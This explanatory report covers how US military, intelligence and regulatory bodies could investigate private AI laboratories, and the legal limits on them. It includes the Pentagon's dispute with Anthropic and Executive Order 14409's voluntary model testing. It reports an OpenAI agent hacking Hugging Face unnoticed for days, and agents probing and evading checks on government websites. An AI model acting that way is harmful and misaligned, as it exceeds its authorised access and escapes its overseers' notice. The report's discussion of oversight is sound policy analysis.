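# Government and Military Oversight of Private AI Laboratories

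## What would an investigator need to find out at a private AI laboratory?

A private AI laboratory is a privately owned organisation that trains and studies advanced AI models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI run the largest ones in the United States. Their strongest systems, known as frontier models, can write software, find security holes in other people's software and carry out parts of scientific research, so armed forces, police and regulators have reasons to want to know what the laboratories are working on. One reason is that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice for about a week, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

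### What a laboratory consists of

A laboratory's offices are ordinary. Its computing happens in clusters, halls full of specialised chips wired together, which are often in another state and owned by another company. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but one of the largest sites it uses is in Abilene, Texas, and belongs to Oracle. Anthropic uses a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that belongs to Amazon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimates that the chips at Abilene have the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison.

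OpenAI and Anthropic normally rent their computing power, from suppliers that include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The power drawn by OpenAI's computers grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic's share-offering documents report a deal for Nvidia chips with SpaceXAI, a competitor, alongside contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several smaller firms, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). Anthropic also told investors that it is moving towards dedicated data centers and chips that it leases directly, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (CNA), so the hardware it uses may become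 easier to locate.

The rest of a laboratory is digital. Its most valuable possession is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The laboratory also holds the code that trains and runs its models, and its training records: the data used, the settings, the logs of each run and the intermediate copies of the weights that engineers save as they go.

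Laboratories also keep transcripts, which record what a model was told, wrote and did during a task. These are probably an investigator's richest source, and there are a great many of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) when explaining why the company was slow to account for its agents' behaviour, The Indian Express reported in *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*.

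Finally, an investigator would need to find out which models the laboratory deploys internally, meaning that it uses them for its own work before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. These models can differ considerably from the public versions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic also spent most of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on its own work, with at least 66% going to training, research and internal use and at most 27% to serving paying customers.

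### Why a walk through the building shows little

An investigator would learn little about what an AI laboratory is working on by looking at its data centers or watching its staff type. A chemical plant is easier to inspect because engineers build it around its product. An inspector who knows the process can follow the pipes from tank to reactor, compare deliveries of raw material with what the plant ships, and take samples that may still contain traces of earlier batches. The racks in a data center look the same whether they are training a new model, answering customers or working on a mathematical problem, and they can switch from one to another within hours. Anthropic told investors that it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides each workload's share.

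An inspector who visits can still count racks, read the electricity meter and look for rooms missing from the plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checks for such hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is more optimistic, and argues that physical inspection of data centers can often substitute for technical checks that nobody has built yet. It is mainly about states checking on one another, though it suggests the methods could also serve domestic regulation. But it assumes that inspectors have extensive access, far more than a guided tour would give them.

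Kwon and Casper compare AI oversight with nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Drug companies likewise send the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing starts and results while it continues. Officials in both industries depend on a steady supply of records and would learn far less from looking around. No comparable supply exists for AI models in internal use. Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. An internal model gets none of this scrutiny, and officials hear about it when the company chooses to tell them.

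### Six kinds of claim

A laboratory might tell a visiting official that it has a single training run under way and does no code-breaking research, meaning research into defeating the encryption that protects messages, payments and state secrets. Checking these two statements is harder than it sounds because they involve six kinds of claim: how much computing the laboratory uses, what it trained, which model is which, what a model can do, what the model is used for, and whether anything else is going on.

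Computing is the most physical of these. Chips need buildings and electricity, and whoever sold or rented them out has invoices. Even so, outsiders mostly have to estimate, because developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have. Epoch AI bases its estimates on power capacity and spending, and calls many of them substantially uncertain. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably had more than a million. Suppose the imaginary laboratory has a million chips and its one training run uses 300,000. The official would then want to know what the other 700,000 are doing. There are innocent explanations, such as serving customers, running small experiments or running models for staff, but the official would have to check those too.

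To establish what the laboratory trained, an investigator would need to reconstruct which data went in, how many arithmetic operations the run took, and which weights came out. It can also be unclear what counts as a single training run, because engineers try out many small runs before a large one and often go on adjusting a model after the main run has finished. Internal models in particular may change continuously because, as Kwon and Casper point out, they have no release date by which a version must be fixed. A research director and an official could therefore count the runs differently even if both were honest.

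The official also needs to know which model is which. A laboratory may hold dozens of versions with similar names: some with extra training for a particular purpose (fine-tuned), some trained to imitate a larger model (distilled), and some without safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists how the models in internal use relate to the public ones near the top of its questions for developers. This matters for testing because a test result describes only the weights the tester was given, which may not be the version the staff use.

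Somebody has to run a model to find out what it can do. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report internal models' scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two standard sets of tasks in AI research and software engineering, though they concede that the best models may already score close to the maximum. Scores also depend on how much computing the model may use on each task, so a low score can result from a weak model or from a test that allowed little computing. At the imaginary laboratory, a high score in mathematics would show that the model might be useful for code-breaking, but not whether anyone had tried to use it that way.

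How a laboratory uses its models is therefore a separate question, and the evidence is in transcripts and people's memories. Charnock and colleagues would ask which tasks the internal models perform, how long they work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. They also ask about safeguards and internal rules, which are more relevant to whether the work is safe than to what it is. Code-breaking research would be hard to identify because it might involve only three mathematicians and a general-purpose model, using the same chips as everybody else, with no training run of its own.

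The claim that nothing else is going on is the hardest to verify, and both of the laboratory's statements contain it, in the words "single" and "no". A laboratory can support a positive claim by producing the weights, the log or the invoice, but it has nothing similar to produce as proof that something doesn't exist. The official needs some assurance that the inventory is complete, with no undeclared cluster, no second account with another cloud company and no transcripts missing from the archive. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this among the difficulties of finding hidden clusters, but holds that whistleblowers and the tracking of chips from owner to owner could still work. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem, in which officials need information to oversee a laboratory but only oversight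 could compel the laboratory to provide it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has set out the access outsiders would need to investigate misbehaviour by an AI agent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this includes being able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Such access would help considerably in checking most of the six claims. But METR's investigator works backwards from a known incident, and someone trying to find out whether a laboratory is doing anything it has not mentioned does not have one.

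### Requests, subpoenas and warrants

Officials in the United States have three basic ways to get this information. The first is a request, which the laboratory may legally decline, although declining may be unwise. The second is a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony, which the recipient can challenge before complying. A subpoena that a regulator issues before any lawsuit is often called a civil investigative demand. The third is a search warrant, a judge's permission for officers to enter and seize evidence, usually without notice.

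The practical difference is largely who does the searching. A laboratory that answers a request chooses what to look for and what to show. Under a subpoena, the laboratory's lawyers and engineers search the files and decide what falls within the order. Under a warrant, officers search within limits set by the judge, and the laboratory usually gets its chance to object afterwards.

Alabama joined other states in a letter of request to OpenAI in early August 2026, and on 24 August its Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen demands covering most parts of a laboratory. The state wants the names of everyone involved in the model testing that led to the July break-in, all materials on the unreleased model, a description of the safety measures, and the names of employees who have raised concerns about the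 safety or security of any testing. On paper, OpenAI must hand over any requested records it controls, wherever they are, including those on a rented computer in Texas. If documents no longer exist, the company must state who destroyed them, when and why.

The instructions on format are outdated. Alabama asks for documents as single-page images on CD-ROM, DVD or external hard drive, unless its lawyers agree to something else. One petabyte of transcripts would fill about 1.4 million CD-ROMs, and even a complete set of page images would not let anyone run the model.

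### Who might come

Six kinds of visitor are likely in the United States, and they want different things.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, is part of the Department of War. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) relays American press reports that the NSA had obtained and was testing Mythos, a frontier model that Anthropic was keeping from the public because of its ability to find security holes. Military investigators, the armed services' own detectives, would need a link to the forces. AI agents probing military websites could provide one. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that agents had probed sites of the Departments of War and Justice, among others, but no case in which they obtained anything that was not already public.

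The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to approach third parties later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and some can also prosecute. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI that touches on a 2025 campus shooting. His *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* includes demands for organisation charts and lists of employees who work on ChatGPT.

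The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, gets access to laboratories by agreement with them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It is small, with a budget of $10 million a year. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the centre's new name as CAISSI.

| Who | What it is | Mainly after |
|---|---|---|
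| NSA | Code-breaking and signals intelligence agency | What a model can do against codes and computer networks |
| Military investigators | Detectives of the armed services | Crimes and security breaches that touch the forces' people, computers or contracts |
| FBI | Federal police and counter-intelligence service | Evidence of federal crimes, such as hacking, and of foreign spying |
| FTC | Federal consumer-protection regulator | Unfair or deceptive conduct towards consumers |
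| State attorney general | A state's chief legal officer | Breaches of state consumer law, sometimes crimes |
| CAISI | Commerce Department testing centre | Measured abilities that bear on national security |

At the imaginary laboratory, these visitors would look into different things. The NSA would care a great deal about the code-breaking and perhaps not at all about the number of training runs. The FTC would have little reason to ask about either unless the laboratory had misled its customers or put them at risk. CAISI could measure how good the model is at the relevant mathematics, but would learn almost nothing from that about whether a second run was going on in another building. None of the six exists mainly to take a full inventory of the laboratory's work.

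## What may military officers do at a private laboratory?

An Army officer who called at the imaginary laboratory to ask about code-breaking would be free to put the question, and the staff would be free not to answer it. The officer could not search a desk, copy a hard drive or stop anyone from leaving. The main obstacle is the Posse Comitatus Act, 18 U.S.C. 1385, which Congress passed in 1878 after federal troops had spent years policing the defeated South. It makes it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an Act of Congress expressly allows it. (A posse comitatus was the band of citizens a sheriff could call out to help catch criminals.)

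### The bar on military policing

Prosecutors have almost never brought a case under the Act. In practice it works through a later law, 10 U.S.C. 275, which requires the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations that keep service members from taking a direct part in searches, seizures, arrests and similar activity when the military helps civilian police. The Pentagon's rules, Instruction 3025.21, also bar interrogating people, collecting evidence and following suspects. They allow indirect help, such as lending equipment, giving expert advice and passing on evidence of crime found during ordinary military work. If the FBI seized a laboratory's files, a military cryptographer could probably explain them, but could not join the raid to select them.

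The bar applies to digital searches too. In *United States v. Dreyer*, an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) used software to search all of Washington State for computers sharing child abuse images, whether or not their owners had any link to the Navy. He found a civilian and passed the evidence to local police. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the agent had broken the restrictions, but it let prosecutors keep the evidence. Prosecutors might therefore be able to use evidence against a San Francisco laboratory even if the laboratory proved that the military had broken the restrictions to get it.

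One of several exceptions, set out in the Pentagon's rules, allows actions whose primary purpose is military, such as investigating offences under military law, guarding bases and protecting classified defence information. Military investigators could look into a leak of classified files from a laboratory, for example. A general interest in research that might one day matter in war would be a much weaker basis for acting, because the exception would then cover most of American industry.

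The Insurrection Act lets the President use troops to enforce federal law when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to do so through the courts. A laboratory that ignored a subpoena would fall far short of this standard, since a judge could fine it or send marshals. Congress has also let the military help in weapons emergencies at the Attorney General's request. In emergencies involving nuclear material, service members may search and arrest people. In those involving chemical or biological weapons, they may do so only when it is necessary for the immediate protection of life and civilian police cannot do it. No similar law covers AI models. A model that could help somebody design a pathogen is not itself a biological weapon, so the biological weapons exception would probably apply only once there was an actual weapon.

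The Act does not apply to the National Guard while a governor commands it, even if the federal government pays. Guard members then have whatever police powers state law gives them, but they lose those powers if the President takes command.

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, still applies under all of these exceptions. The exceptions let soldiers do some of what police do, and police normally need a warrant or the owner's consent to search a private office.

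### Investigators and the inspector general

Many of the military's detectives are civilians. The Army, Navy and Air Force each run a criminal investigative service, and the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, runs a fourth, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service. Congress has given civilian agents of all four the power to carry out warrants and make arrests, so they are the people from the Department of War most likely to come to a laboratory with law enforcement powers.

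These detectives need a link to the forces, which might be a bribe, a false invoice or a faked test result on a defence contract. If the laboratory has no contract, the link might be a break-in to a Navy network by one of its agents. In a case under military law, a military judge can also issue warrants for electronic communications, which could produce a soldier's conversations with a chatbot. These would show what the soldier had asked but very little about the company's research.

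The inspector general has broader power through administrative subpoenas, which can demand documents and data in any medium and, since 2009, testimony from people outside the federal government. The inspector general can issue one without a judge's approval or evidence of a crime, but if a company refuses to comply, the government must go to court to enforce it. Congress has expressly exempted the inspector general's investigations from the Posse Comitatus Act.

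In *United States v. Westinghouse Electric* (1986), the Third Circuit enforced a subpoena from the Pentagon's inspector general for the company's internal audit reports. The court asked mainly whether the demand was relevant to a lawful inquiry and not too vague or burdensome. If a laboratory had sold the Pentagon a model and promised that it had passed certain safety tests, the inspector general could demand the test results, transcripts and related emails, and could make a good case for the training records as well. Records about an unrelated model in the company's research department would be harder to obtain, because the inquiry has to concern the Pentagon's own programmes and operations. At a laboratory with no defence business, the inspector general might be able to subpoena records about a contractor that used the laboratory's products, but not conduct a general survey of the laboratory's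 research.

### Security reviews and audits

A company that handles classified information needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company can protect that information. Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the rules. For most defence work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants the clearance and then reviews the company periodically. Its reviewers check who has access to classified information, how the company stores it, whether foreigners own or influence the company, and how the company watches for disloyal employees. The company must also report suspicious contacts and certain changes in its ownership.

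Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But a security review checks how well a company protects classified information, so the reviewer would have no particular reason to ask what researchers doing unclassified work were training. A company also can't apply for a clearance by itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires one. A laboratory with no classified work therefore has no clearance to lose and doesn't undergo these reviews.

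When the price of a Pentagon contract depends on a company's costs, standard clauses let government auditors examine the records behind those costs, usually until three years after the final payment. The Defense Contract Audit Agency can subpoena these records, but its subpoena power is narrower than the inspector general's. In 1988 the Fourth Circuit refused to let the agency subpoena the general internal audits of a shipbuilder, Newport News. An auditor at an AI laboratory could ask how much computing time the company had charged to a military project. This would help in counting training runs, but only those the government had paid for. A laboratory that sells the Pentagon a standard commercial service at a fixed price is not subject to most of these audits.

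Audit rights are usually even weaker in "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created to attract companies deterred by procurement rules. The parties can negotiate most audit terms. For prototype deals above $5 million, the law generally requires companies to give access to Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, but it exempts a company that has not accepted a government audit clause in any other agreement during the previous year. Anthropic's July 2025 deal with the Pentagon's AI office, worth up to $200 million over two years, was an other transaction agreement. If a laboratory has no agreement with the government, officers have nothing to audit.

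### What intelligence officers may collect

Much of American military intelligence works under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended. Its protections for "United States persons" cover companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them, so OpenAI and Anthropic are US persons.

The order allows intelligence agencies to collect public information, information that a company agrees to provide, and foreign intelligence, including some about companies. But agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about "the domestic activities of United States persons", such as a laboratory's secret code-breaking project in California. The order also restricts physical searches and undisclosed membership of American organisations, so an NSA officer could not simply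 take a job at the laboratory under a false name. Wiretapping the company for intelligence purposes would normally require an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, based on evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. A foreign spy on the staff could justify such an order, but the FBI would normally take the lead.

The protection has gaps. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of that blog, points out that an agency may keep Americans' data that it picks up incidentally while looking for something else, and may then search it for a particular person. It can also buy data from companies and analyse it. An American laboratory's messages to a colleague abroad might therefore end up in an NSA database, and a data broker might sell information about its employees. These are scraps compared with the laboratory's own files, though,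 and collecting them on purpose to study the company would run into the order's main prohibition. (The NSA's testing of frontier models is a separate matter, because laboratories provide those by agreement.)

These routes are open whether or not the laboratory has a defence contract, so intelligence rules are the main protection for a laboratory without one. Those rules let a military officer do little more there than make requests.

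### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon also has influence as a customer. In 2026 it used that influence against Anthropic in a dispute over what the military could do with Claude, the company's model.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for the public. They permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

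In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that the government can already buy huge amounts of data about Americans, and that it was mainly kept from reading all of it by the cost of labour, which AI removes. It adds that the specific limits on autonomous weapons are mostly in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

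The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had not raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Michael later said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had told the military it would have to telephone the company in real time to get an exception. This would be a serious objection if the contract was meant to work that way, since nobody wants to wait for a supplier's approval during an operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, interpreted the leaders' statement as an offer to permit exceptions and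 found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in military decisions.

### An ultimatum and two designations

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might declare it essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, allows the President to direct industrial production for national defence and to demand information. Hegseth did not carry out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed it.

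Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This would have covered a parts supplier that used Claude only to schedule staff holidays. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised such a ban.

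The formal designation came on 3 March, under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The difference in wording turned out to be very important. According to Astral Codex Ten, no American company had been designated a supply chain risk before.

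Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during military operations if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also cited the company's hostility in the press, and a report that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The technical part of this argument was wrong. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test any replacement before installing it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. This is possible in principle, because tests do not reveal everything about a model. The judges who later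 heard the case in Washington raised this problem themselves, and one of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so its only remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

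The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and used its models for more than a year, yet the Pentagon's senior technology official still misunderstood who controlled them. Buying the models let the military test them but gave it little knowledge of the company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not concern access to the company's research.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to go to two courts because two statutes were involved. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for the company on almost every point. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking publicly about the limits of military AI, and had denied it the notice and chance to reply that due process requires. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on contract terms.

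Much of Lin's reasoning concerned what officials did at the time. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential only days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the government was discussing work with the company on its unreleased Mythos model. Lin found these actions hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure, which called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and had not told Congress which milder measures it had considered.

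The government argued that it would have made the same decision because Anthropic refused its terms, even if the company had never spoken to a journalist, and that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. It also asked Judge Lin to defer to the Pentagon's predictions about security. Lin accepted that courts owe deference on such matters, but not when officials could give no specific reason to expect sabotage. She also noted that the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

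The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, when it considered section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the word "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive, so Anthropic could be a supply chain risk while acting in good faith. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but holding that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear it would train a later version to refuse something the military needed.

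The judges in Washington accepted Lin's reading of section 3252, so the two decisions are compatible on the statutes. The decisions differ on why the Pentagon acted. Katsas found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses", since it had never retaliated during the company's years of advocacy and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. He also accepted that the need for speed justified letting Anthropic object only after the Pentagon had acted, and that the Pentagon could choose to stop using Claude altogether rather than review its uses one at a time, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

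Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only similar acts. It would then not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as her opinion is quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The National Law Review's analysis suggests that the majority's broad reading could apply to any software company that can send out an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If so, the Pentagon could threaten to designate almost any technology supplier whose terms it disliked.

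### Where the case stands

Lin's order has removed the designation under section 3252, but the one under section 4713 remains in force. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other federal agencies may keep using it. In practice, it is unclear which contractor work the ban covers. The National Law Review's analysis raises the question of whether it covers an accounting program that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract, and predicts that some contractors will avoid the question by dropping Anthropic altogether.

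On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

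It is hard to tell how much the dispute has hurt Anthropic. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but her first injunction blocked the broadest of them within a month. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, neither of which was one of the two restrictions that Lin's court examined. The article also mentions a CNBC report that the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

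A laboratory without a defence contract would be less exposed to this kind of pressure, but a designation under section 4713 could still make it lose some sales to companies that work for the Pentagon. If it sold nothing to those companies either, the Pentagon would have no purchases to withhold.

### Michael's threat of export controls

In October 2026 Michael vowed to use "a range of executive tools", including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. This form of pressure does not depend on purchasing. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee may count as an export.

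This could affect the imaginary laboratory even if it had never dealt with the military, provided it had customers abroad or foreign researchers on its staff, as the large laboratories do. Michael could not impose such controls himself. The Commerce Department administers the ones that cover most commercial technology, and the Pentagon advises on them. But he also sits on the President's task force on superintelligence, so a laboratory would have reason to think carefully before declining a polite request from his office.

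## What do laboratories show the US government by agreement?

Federal officials see unreleased AI models mainly because the laboratories agree to show them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has had testing agreements with developers since 2024. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA and other security agencies a larger role in the testing. Formally, a laboratory may decline either arrangement.

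### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers laboratories. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, to develop a classified benchmarking process to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly how well it can find and exploit security holes. A model that exceeds a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model".

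The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House), the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the NSA's director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the NSA a gatekeeper, which implies both. The firm also warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, because the criteria are classified.

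Section 3 also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

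The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer five days, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. If a laboratory planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. A draft of the order had asked for at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access* (2026).

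Access also depends on "appropriate" terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (that someone with authorised access leaks or steals the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The terms on use could determine what officials may do with what they learn, such as whether testers may share their findings with the FTC. The order leaves the content of all these terms to the framework.

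The last part of section 3 states that the section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The order cites no particular statute, only the President's authority under the Constitution and the laws. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that an executive order cannot create new duties or penalties for companies unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted. The order therefore sets out what agencies must build, but gives them no new power to make a laboratory use it.

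### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but has not published it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes it as a seven-page document dated 31 July. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that those present agreed to the arrangement. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, so the companies are largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

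Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't define either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several agencies examine it. Officials encouraged the companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

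Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, has tried to get the document through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued in September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, and that the group was asking only for the unclassified part. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. It withheld the framework partly under the Act's national security exemption, which applies only to classified information. This is hard to reconcile with what a White House official said in August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official implied that the framework was unclassified but said officials would not "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified.

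The government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages, sent between late June and mid-September, in which officials told laboratories which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. Officials were therefore clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The government explained that it derives these partners from confidential customer lists that companies submit to the National Cyber Director's office, so laboratories are also showing the White House who their customers are. The only record it offered on the framework's legal authority was a draft executive order from May.

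According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, nobody outside the process could say with confidence in October which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework itself, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Some evidence on the last point comes from September, when the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of a Politico story. A senior official defended this as the policy for every new frontier model from an American company. It is unclear whether the rule is in the seven-page framework or was made separately.

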